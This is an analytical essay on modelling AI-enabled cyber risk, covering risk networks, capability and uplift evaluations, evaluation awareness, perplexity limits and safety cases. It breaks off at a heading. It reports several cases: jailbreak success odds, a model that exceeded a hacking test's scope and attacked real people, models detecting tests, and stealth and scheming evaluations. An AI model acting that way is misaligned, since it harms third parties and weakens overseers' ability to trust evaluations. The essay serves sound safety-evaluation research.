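The percentages in the table are still guesses, and each one covers many possible events. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* offers only an illustrative network for phishing and doesn't estimate the actual risk. Its sample threshold depends partly on whether AI causes "a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", and the paper concedes that this wording keeps some of the vagueness it criticizes in companies' thresholds. People can use a network to estimate the probability of a given loss, but they still have to decide how much loss is intolerable.

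The paper suggests several ways to test a network. Experts could check whether the arrows make sense and whether an important variable is missing. Researchers could also give the network the data available before a known incident and see whether it would have predicted the incident.

A network can be complex even when its variables are coarse. A yes-or-no outcome with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues add that a standard network cannot directly represent feedback, such as attackers changing tactics after defenses improve.

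### What each extra step costs

An analyst who estimates the chance of success at each step of an attack will make small errors, and multiplying the estimates can compound them into a large one. In a two-step chain, raising each estimate from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the overall estimate from 0.64 to 0.81. In a ten-step chain, the same change more than triples the overall estimate, from 0.11 to 0.35.

This comparison is slightly unfair to detailed models, because people divide an attack into steps partly to make each one easier to judge. Ten estimates that are each 12.5% too high multiply to about the same overall error as two that are each 80% too high. So the longer chain is worthwhile if an expert could be that far wrong about a broad step but would be nearly right about a narrow one.

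Errors can also cancel out. If the true probability is 0.85 for all ten steps and the analyst puts five at 0.8 and five at 0.9, the result is 19% instead of 20%. But an expert who is too impressed by AI will probably overestimate every step.

Another problem with narrow steps, according to Murray and colleagues, is that two experts may each picture a different way of completing a step, so their combined estimates may not correspond to any attack that could happen. If both experts estimate the chance that an attacker gets in by any means, they are at least estimating the same thing.

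More quantities also mean more relationships between them. A model with *n* quantities has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five quantities have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models treat the quantities as independent, which is rarely justified because AI abilities tend to improve together.

The SaferAI method deals with part of this problem by asking experts for the chance of success at each stage given success at the one before. But it does not account for the possibility that more people may attempt an attack when it becomes easier. In the invented figures for novices, an average of 3,000 attempts and a 6% chance of success give 180 intrusions a year. Suppose those averages come from two equally likely futures, one with 1,000 attempts and a 2% chance of success, and the other with 5,000 attempts and a 10% chance. The first would produce 20 intrusions and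 the second 500, for an average of 260. Multiplying the two averages therefore misses almost a third of the expected intrusions.

An analyst could estimate all 45 relationships, but each estimate would add uncertainty, possibly enough to cancel the benefit. Using fewer quantities is often better.

### What 22 experts made of the proposals

Jackson and colleagues' report on risk modeling draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. Its comparison of the two approaches is therefore well informed, but it isn't independent, because Jackson also led the work on risk thresholds and Murray is another of the report's co-authors.

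Like Dung, the report warns that models built from selected scenarios may give only a lower bound on total risk. Nobody has an objective test for how many scenarios are enough, even in cybersecurity, where the categories are fairly well established. The sum of the scenarios is a lower bound only if their estimates are not too high, because nine overestimated scenarios could add up to more than the true total.

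Some participants doubted that current data justify more complex models. When the evidence is poor, finer detail can give a false sense of accuracy, because the results depend heavily on assumptions nobody has checked. The cyber study's range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion at least shows how uncertain the result is. A reader who saw only a central estimate of about $100 million might think the figure was well established.

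Participants increasingly agreed that the right model depends on the decision it informs. A regulator judging whether a risk has crossed a threshold needs a model that is clear about the region around that threshold, while a developer choosing between safeguards needs one that accurately shows how each would interrupt the harm. A single model built for both purposes may distort either answer.

The report also recommends building several models with different assumptions and comparing them, as weather forecasters do. If two models give different estimates of annual damage but both rank account suspension above better filters, a developer has some reason to start with account suspension. This is useful as long as the models are really different, since two models that rely on the same experts may give the same result because they contain the same mistake.

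All of these models are hard to check against events because the catastrophes people most want to predict have not happened. Analysts can still vary the inputs and see whether the conclusions change. If the conclusions stay the same, the model is stable, but it may still be wrong.

### Pricing harms nobody has imagined

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) try to deal with the scenarios that nobody has selected. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. They aim to keep moving events out of the last group.

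They propose that one team write detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including what caused them and what might have limited the damage. A separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers would combine the results. The teams would repeat this regularly. Keeping the teams separate is sensible, because people who have just written a vivid story are poor judges of how likely it is.

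The inspiration for using detailed scenarios comes from terrorism insurance. In 2024, a US government program asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive cesium from a specific street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a specific Tuesday. That exact attack will almost certainly never happen, but the time and place help insurers find the insured buildings nearby and add up the losses. Because the insurers had to estimate only the losses, the precedent is much better evidence that underwriters can estimate the cost of an imagined event than that they can estimate its probability.

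To turn stories into a risk estimate, Carpenter and colleagues begin with a simple model from insurance, the *compound Poisson process*. Events happen at random times, and each causes a loss of random size. The total loss X up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of events so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. If the size of the losses does not depend on how often events happen, the expected annual loss is the number of events expected per year times the average loss.

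Suppose the story-writing team imagines a novice whose AI agent disables a bookkeeping service used by thousands of small companies. The underwriters put the loss at $5 billion and the chance at 1% a year. That adds $50 million to the expected annual loss, more than twice the $21.6 million from all the ordinary intrusions in the first table. If the chance is actually 0.1%, it adds only $5 million. One imagined event can therefore make up most of the total, and an error in its estimated probability can change the total by more than all the ordinary intrusions contribute.

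If the underwriters price each story exactly as written, even hundreds of stories could add up to a total that is far too low, because something as specific as an attack on a named bookkeeping service in March has a tiny probability. If they price each story as an example of a broader class, they may count the same event several times, since attacks on a bookkeeping service and a payroll service may belong to the same class. It would be better to use the detailed story to estimate the loss, and a broader description that does not overlap with others to estimate the probability.

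Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that their process gives better estimates than relying on past events alone. They are probably right, but that baseline is easy to beat, because a harm that has never happened has a historical rate of zero. They also accept that no process can remove uncertainty about events nobody has thought of. If several rounds of writing produce nothing new, the list may be nearly complete, or the writers may have run out of ideas. Even so, the process would improve on a model in which unlisted routes have zero probability.

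### Choosing the level of detail

Developers can reasonably use causal chains to choose safeguards and coarser models to judge whether risk crosses a threshold. A safeguard acts at a particular point in the chain, so the developer needs to know what happens there. Many errors in a chain also matter less when the developer is only comparing safeguards. If the true number of attempts, both with and without the model, were twice the number in the first table, every total would double, but cutting attempts would still do more good than cutting the average loss.

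A risk estimate that will be compared with a threshold has to include routes to harm that nobody has described. Specific causal chains can sometimes show that a risk is above the threshold, because if well-supported estimates for a few scenarios already exceed it, the missing scenarios can only add to the total. They can't show that the risk is below the threshold, but a coarser model can if its estimates cover the whole class of harm.

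There is a good case against this rule. Nobody has yet used a coarse network to produce a serious estimate of whether AI has crossed a cyber threshold, while the chain-based study gives numbers that people can criticize. A broad variable such as "defenses keep pace" may also hide guesswork that a chain would expose. Even when used to choose safeguards, though, chains tend to exaggerate the benefit of blocking one step when attackers could go around it.

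The two decisions are also difficult to keep apart. When a risk crosses a threshold, the developer has to add safeguards and then find out whether the risk has fallen far enough. If the causal chain predicts that refusing hacking requests will halve the success rate, but the coarse model has no variable for refusals, the developer cannot tell whether it has.

These objections are reasons to connect the models. The coarse model should include a variable for each safeguard under consideration, and the chain can supply an estimate of its effect. The analyst should also compare the two totals. If the chain gives annual losses of $21.6 million and a coarse estimate based on insurance claims gives $60 million, the difference may come from routes the chain leaves out or from a mistake in either model. Until someone can explain the difference, the developer should compare the higher figure with the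 threshold, since wrongly deciding that an AI model is safe is usually the worse mistake.

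## Testing a class of harm with capability evaluations

Both kinds of risk model depend on evidence about what the AI model can do, much of it from capability evaluations. Evaluators can't directly test for a class of harm such as "damaging intrusions by novices", so they have to decide which ability the harm depends on, how much of that ability would be worrying, which safe task can stand in for the real activity, and what score counts as a pass. The table lists these choices for two classes of cyber harm.

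| Step | Intrusions by novices | A national disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Harm class | Novices break into small companies and cause large losses | A cyberattack does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| Ability it depends on | Carrying out most of an intrusion without expert guidance | Defeating strong defenses in new ways |
| Capability threshold | Given a plain request, the model gets into an ordinary small company's network at least one time in ten | Given only a broad goal, the model devises and carries out a new attack on a hardened target |
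| Proxy task | A practice copy of a small company's network | A simulated network that experts have tried to secure |
| Pass mark | Three successes in 30 attempts | One success that experts confirm is new |

The column on novices is invented. The threshold in the other column paraphrases one of two ways a model can reach "Critical", the top cyber rating in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI also gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help.

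If an evaluation tests for a 10% success rate with a pass mark of three successes in 30 attempts, a model whose true rate is exactly 10% will fall short 41% of the time. Requiring only one success reduces this to 4%, but a model with a true rate of 2% will then pass about 45% of the time. It is safer to set a low pass mark and do more runs if the model passes.

OpenAI was similarly cautious before releasing GPT-6 Astra, writing that early results were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time." Developers have a reason to pay for better tests if they treat doubt as a pass, and a reason to avoid them if they treat it as a fail.

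### Proxy tasks wear out

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a set of capture-the-flag challenges. The Decoder reports that the model solved about 95% of those at the "technical non-expert" level, 85% at the apprentice level and 73% at the expert level. The labels describe how hard the challenges are, so the 95% is not the success rate of non-experts who use the model.

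Two years earlier, the best models could barely handle beginners' tasks. When models improve this quickly, a proxy task soon becomes too easy to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about some of the older ones in training. Either way, an evaluator with only the older version could not have measured any further improvement.

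A set of tasks graded by difficulty stays useful longer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on real systems, which the company groups by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, so the set is still hard enough to measure improvement in the next model.

### From the practice network to a real one

A test result supports a claim about harm only if three inferences hold: that a model that succeeds at the proxy task could also do the real task, that people would therefore achieve more with the model, and that more harm would follow as a result.

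AISI's cyber ranges mainly test whether the model could carry out a real attack. A *cyber range* is a simulated network that a model has to work through by itself. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents results from the hardest of these ranges, which imitates a company's network and has no deliberately planted way in. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The times and costs in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

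| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

If runs are independent, 12 successes in 12 attempts imply a success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. That figure applies only to this network under these conditions, and the conditions were unusual. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives a full account of them:

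- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold.
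- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

The result is strong evidence that both Astra models can work their way through a fairly well-defended network without human help. This matters a lot for the claim about novices, because nobody with hacking skill has to direct the models. Almost anyone who wants to rob a company could also afford the cost. AISI concludes that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

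The result doesn't show that the models could have broken in from outside, avoided a security team or done real damage once they had control. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately. The setup error makes the current test more relevant to a novice who buys access from another criminal, since that novice also starts with a foothold. Many small companies are easier targets than Zero Energy, though a real network may contain obstacles that the simulation lacks.

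GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence than the successes of the models that followed it. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts, and calls the results as a whole "a floor, not a ceiling".

### From ability to uplift

An *uplift trial* measures how much a model helps people complete tasks. In a simple design, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give both the same tasks and time, and let only one group use the model. The uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates. If the comparison group can use search engines and older models, the uplift measures what the new model adds to the tools people already have. A developer needs to know this before releasing the model.

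RAND's trial with chatbots available in August 2025 found no statistically significant uplift on hacking challenges, but this doesn't show that there was none. A trial can miss a real effect if it has too few participants. Suppose 4% of novices succeed at a hard task without a model and 12% succeed with it. In a trial with 50 people in each group, the most likely result is about two successes without the model and six with it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 27% of the time, so the researchers would have to report a tripled success rate as not significant. They would need roughly 180 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

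Trials of this size are expensive, and they are slow compared with the pace at which models change. When Sperisen and colleagues repeated RAND's challenges with an AI agent, they used a cheaper substitute, prompting the agent themselves as a novice might. This substitute works better the more of the job the agent does. It would have worked poorly in 2025, when a novice had to understand a chatbot's advice and act on it.

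Even with a capable agent, using professional evaluators in place of novices can overstate uplift. Evaluators know how to install an agent, notice when it has gone wrong and judge whether it has finished, and they cannot easily set that knowledge aside. A small trial in which real novices use the agent would show how much this knowledge affects the results.

Uplift also depends on which version of the model people can access. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a novice can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. The real figure could be lower, because OpenAI may restrict an account after repeated attempts, or higher, because people share tricks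 that work.

The Zero Energy result cannot replace an uplift trial because it measures the models' ability with the safeguards off, and most novices will use the models with the safeguards on. The result applies more closely to someone who has found a reliable way around the safeguards, or who will use an equally capable model without them if one becomes available.

### From uplift to harm

Suppose a good trial finds that a model raises novices' success rate from 4% to 12%. If 50 novices a year would try to break into companies, the model would add four intrusions a year, and if 5,000 would try, it would add 400. The trial can't show how many would try, because the researchers chose how many volunteers to recruit. An estimate of attempts has to come from the police, insurers and incident response firms.

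The volunteers may also differ from the people who would do harm. Someone paid to spend a day on a challenge may give up sooner than someone hoping to collect a ransom. On the other hand, volunteers don't risk prison, and they are finished when they solve the challenge, while a criminal still has to turn access into money.

Large uplift need not lead to large harm. If the same model helps companies find and repair their weaknesses first, attackers could succeed less often against real targets even as they succeed more often on a fixed practice network. Conversely, an improvement too small for a trial to detect could cause many extra intrusions if thousands of people attempt them.

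A capability evaluation is best at estimating one number in a risk model, such as the chance that an attempt succeeds. Treating that number as the whole risk model is risky, even though it is often the only one anyone has measured carefully.

### How much a clean record proves

Evaluators also test how models behave. As with a class of harm, nobody can list every instance of a class of behavior, so evaluators usually test a sample. Suppose an evaluator writes 25 scenarios in which an AI agent could cheat on a task, runs each one equally often, and finds that the agent cheats in 0.8% of runs.

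The agent could have that average because it cheats occasionally in all 25 scenarios, or because it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. The difference matters to a company whose work resembles that one scenario.

Sometimes an evaluator sees no failures at all. If a model fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

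p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 30 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, and with 300, about 1%. To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million clean trials.

The trials also have to be independent. An evaluator could reach 300 trials by running each of 25 scenarios 12 times. If the model's behavior depends almost entirely on the scenario, the repeats add very little information, and the 300 trials count as about 25. The bound is then about 11% of scenarios, and it assumes that the evaluator drew them at random from the situations in which the model will be used, though in practice people write the scenarios they can think of.

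Even a valid bound on a model's failure rate may not help much when an attacker chooses the requests. The bound applies only to requests like those in the sample, and an attacker will look for different ones. A model that refuses 300 ordinary hacking requests may still fail often when someone searches for wording that works.

### When the model suspects a test

A test may differ from real use simply because the model notices that it is a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes the finding that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.)

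Suppose an evaluator had 300 clean runs, but the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 96% of them. Only the other 12 would show how it behaves when it has voiced no suspicion. Twelve clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, compared with 1% for 300. The 22% figure may be too high, since the model might behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, or too low, since a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

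cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls the desirable property *evaluation invariance*, meaning that a model behaves consistently whether or not it believes that somebody is testing it. Anthropic reported that 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored high for awareness of a test, up from between 32% and 36% for three other recent models. This is a narrower measure than AISI's, since a high score requires signs inside the model that the awareness shaped a choice. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about which way the awareness changes behavior, or by how much.

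To correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested, evaluators need to know how much that suspicion changes its behavior. They could run the same scenarios with more and fewer signs of artificiality and compare the results. If the failure rate barely changes, a high rate of suspicion matters much less.

Suspicion weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones, because a model can fail on purpose to hide an ability but can't break into Zero Energy without having the ability to do so. Bad behavior in a test is also harder to dismiss than it might seem. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, a hacking challenge with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations.

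Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers, and recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since a model that mistakes a real situation for a simulation can do as much damage as one that disregards harm to real people.

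The incident also shows that a test can reveal a different class of harm from the one it was designed for. AISI was testing whether Mythos 5 could hack, and learned that it might attack people it had not been asked to target. An evaluator who recorded only whether the model solved the challenge would have missed this.

### A limit that names no harm

All of these tests start from some idea of what might go wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a trigger that doesn't require one (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Developers would use *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to inform shared safety standards. They would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone.

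Developers calculate perplexity after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of a very large body of text. Perplexity is the exponential of the *loss*, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower values of both.

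OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it has kept out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began resolving open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76.

A limit on perplexity specifies no attacker, victim, method or type of damage, so it is as abstract as the claim that a model could do harm. But it is less vague, because a developer can measure which side of the limit a model is on. It could also catch a model whose dangerous abilities nobody had thought to test, which a list of harm classes cannot do.

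Because the measure is abstract, somebody has to choose the limit without knowing which capabilities models would have beyond it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve. Pachocki also lists detachment from actionable evaluations among the proposal's difficulties. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea on November 30, but according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

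Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that loss does not reflect *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of the figures behind this argument, including scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

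| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's second drawback is that developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates the risk of gaming with a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability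 to a letter that occurs in text. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

The last drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evading monitoring is much closer to a class of harm than perplexity is, and evaluators can design proxy tasks for it. Kaplan also raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

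Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms but still favor the proposal. They think there are already good reasons to slow AI development, so they don't need the limit to mark where a particular danger begins. They are more worried that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and could then catch up very quickly if somebody relaxed or broke it. Their argument is reasonable for anyone who shares the premise, but it justifies the perplexity limit as a way to slow progress, so evidence of danger must come from elsewhere.

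Perplexity misses much of what determines whether novices can carry out intrusions. Switching off a finished model's safeguards does not change its pretraining loss, but it could greatly expand what a novice can do. A new low in perplexity would be a good reason to rerun the more specific tests, though a high value would not justify skipping them.

The proposal also depends on progress in monitoring, which may be slow. In the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI draws on this report in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. If these properties keep weakening, developers that had agreed to wait for better monitoring might have to wait a long time, or face strong pressure to choose an easier milestone.

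## Arguing from classes of harm in a safety case

In a safety case, the developer writes out the argument that connects test results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough to release, which the results do not show by themselves. Suppose a developer lists twenty hazards and shows that it has controlled each one. To conclude that the model is safe enough, it must also argue that the list leaves out nothing important and that the small risks remaining from the twenty hazards are acceptable when added together.

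Let p₁ to p₂₀ be upper limits on the yearly chance of serious harm from each listed hazard, and let u be the chance of serious harm from everything else. Then

P(harm) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p₂₀ + u

If each of the 20 listed hazards has at most a 0.1% chance, together they contribute at most 2%. A developer that has set itself a limit of 1% cannot yet show that it meets the limit, even though every hazard looks well controlled. Better safeguards may bring the 2% down, but the developer still has no figure for u. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

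### A claim tree for novice intrusions

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for cyber risk in a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. The author starts with a broad claim and replaces it with narrower ones until a test result or some other evidence can support each of them directly. A side-claim states what has to be true for one of these steps to work. Adapted to intrusions by novices, the tree looks like this:

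- Releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
  - Known kinds of attack create no unacceptable risk.
    - The model cannot raise a novice to the level of a security apprentice.
      - It scores below apprentice level on tests of finding weaknesses in software.
      - It scores below apprentice level on tests of exploiting them.
      - Side-claim: a model that fails these tests could not give novices that much help against a real company.
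      - Side-claim: the evaluators drew out the model's best performance.
    - Side-claim: the developer has tested the easiest ways of causing unacceptable harm.
  - New kinds of attack create no unacceptable risk, because the developer will notice them and respond in time.
  - Side-claim: every attack is of either a known kind or a new kind.

The last side-claim is true by definition, so the tree covers every possible attack. But the branch on new attacks contains everything nobody has thought of, so the developer has nothing to test there. The developer supports that branch with monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case and a plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm could outpace the response, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer also cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.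 Monitoring is a reasonable response to harms that build up over months, but some intrusions now take less than three hours.

The side-claim about the easiest attacks saves the developer from listing every attack, because a model that cannot help with the least demanding ones probably cannot help with harder ones either. This works only if the tasks that are harder for people are also harder for the model. A model might lose track of a long task that a beginner could finish, yet spot flaws in code that experts miss. Such a model would be very useful to experts despite being useless to novices, so a developer should test some of the hard tasks too.

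The tree treats each claim as either true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could assign probabilities instead. If the argument needs ten independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the developer can be only about 60% sure that all ten are true. If one is false, the model may still be safe, but the developer can no longer use the argument to show that it is.

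For the strongest models of December 2026, a claim near the bottom of the tree fails. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra got through AISI's hardest practice network in every run, so OpenAI can hardly claim that the model lacks the ability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rest on inability, and later ones on the argument that dangerous capabilities will not be used to cause unacceptable harm. For intrusions by novices, the developer would have to argue that its refusals and account checks hold up. That argument has a completeness problem too, because the safeguards have to work against requests that nobody has tried.

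### Ways to supply the missing premise

An inability argument relies on a condition that every path to the harm shares. If the model lacks an ability that they all need, the developer does not have to list the paths. In terms of probability,

P(harm) ≤ P(the model has the ability) + P(harm by a path that does not need it)

Capability evaluations can reduce the first term but not the second. To show that the second is small, the developer needs a good argument about how the harm would occur.

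A developer can instead search for hazards, using methods such as STPA, and document the search. To check the search, two teams can work separately and compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. If the teams are independent and all the hazards are equally easy to find, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 12, or 25. Together the teams have found 23, so about two are missing. With only five hazards in common, the estimate would be 60, and half would be missing.

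This estimate is probably too low, because teams with similar training tend to find the same obvious hazards and miss the same obscure ones. It also depends on how broadly the teams describe each hazard, so they have to agree on this before they count. A description as broad as "a novice robs a company" will match an entry on almost any list, while a detailed scenario will match hardly anything.

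The developer can also limit how people use the model. Suppose it sells an agent only to companies that want to test their own networks, checks who owns each network, and blocks connections to all others. A novice then has far fewer ways to use the agent to rob a stranger: the ownership check fails, somebody steals a customer's account, or the agent gets past the block. The developer can examine each of these closely. But the limits remove much of what makes a general-purpose model worth buying, and they work only if the developer can enforce them.

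These approaches roughly match the types of claim that *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identified in a review of 112 studies. *Capability-based* claims rest on what the system cannot do, whether because of the model itself or restrictions such as a ban on internet access. *Constraint-based* claims hold only within stated limits, such as use by authorized employees. *Assertion-based* claims state, without such conditions, that a system is acceptably safe or at least as safe as something else. An unconditional claim of safety depends most heavily on a complete search, because it cannot rely on a missing ability or a narrow setting.

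Arguing that a model is "at least as safe" as its predecessor is reasonable for a small update, since any harm missing from the developer's list was presumably there before, but the argument is weak for a model with new abilities. Small changes can also accumulate. If a developer accepts each version that misbehaves up to 5% more often than the last, ten updates could raise the rate by 63%. Lee and colleagues found that comparative claims often leave out whether anyone had established the safety of the older system, and that no more than about a tenth of the studies connected claims to monitoring and decisions after release, which is when an incomplete list would start to matter.

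### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Phuong and co-authors (2025) at Google DeepMind made an inability argument about scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own goals. Their paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro used inside the company. The argument has two main steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both *stealth*, the ability to act without its overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans, and at least basic *situational awareness*, which includes knowing facts about itself and its deployment and being able to use them.
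2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The first step supplies the completeness premise. If that premise is true, nobody has to list the ways a scheming model could do damage or prove that the model's goals are good. For the second step, Phuong and co-authors ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

Needing two abilities may add little to the argument's strength if the tests for both can fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the tests missed the model's stealth and a 5% chance that they missed its situational awareness. If the errors are independent, the chance that the model has both abilities is only 0.25%. But a single problem, such as a model deliberately doing badly on tests, could affect both sets of results, raising the chance to as much as 5%. A 10% chance that the first step is wrong would matter more than either figure.

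Phuong and co-authors supported the first step by comparing AI systems with employees. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. They acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect because an AI system may act faster than people, have more opportunities to do harm, or be better than any human at a skill such as programming.

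### What the outside reviewers found

In April 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reported the results of an independent review. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little contact with Google DeepMind. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of people who write a safety case for their own product.

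The paper describes three threats, in which a model sabotages code, research or decisions. The reviewers called these a useful starting point but saw no sign that they came from a recognized method. They also found no *hazard log* (a record of each hazard's causes, consequences and severity) and no argument that the list of threats was complete. Google DeepMind may have had such documents and not published them.

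The top-level claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", was also much broader than the argument, which covered only harm through scheming. Read literally, the claim would cover a novice using the model to rob a company, which doesn't require the model to have stealth or situational awareness. The company's safety framework deals with misuse separately, but the reviewers noted that it does not cover combinations of misuse and misalignment.

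"Severe harm" had no definition either, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They also made their own diagram of the deployed system, with eleven components including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. The tests examined only one component, the language model. The others could supply some of the knowledge or concealment that the model lacked on its own.

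The reviewers then graded how strongly the evidence supported each claim.

| Ability | Narrow claim | Support | Broad claim | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | The model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on these tests | Moderate | It lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| Situational awareness | The model does not reliably show the behavior that these tests measure | Moderate | It lacks the basic awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

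Part of the problem was that nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness measured essentially the same skill, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model could also fail them by giving up too easily or using its tools badly. On stealth, the reviewers thought only two of the five tests meaningfully supported the claim, and two others gave weak evidence against it. In one of those two, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56% of the time without being detected.

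These grades are judgments rather than measurements, and the reviewers said the exercise of grading was more useful than the results. They could not tell whether the company had relied on the case to release the model, so they may have held a research paper to the standards of a deployment decision. If so, the missing documents are easier to excuse, but the evidence is no stronger. The reviewers praised the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and possible flaws.

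### Do two accidents refute the premise?

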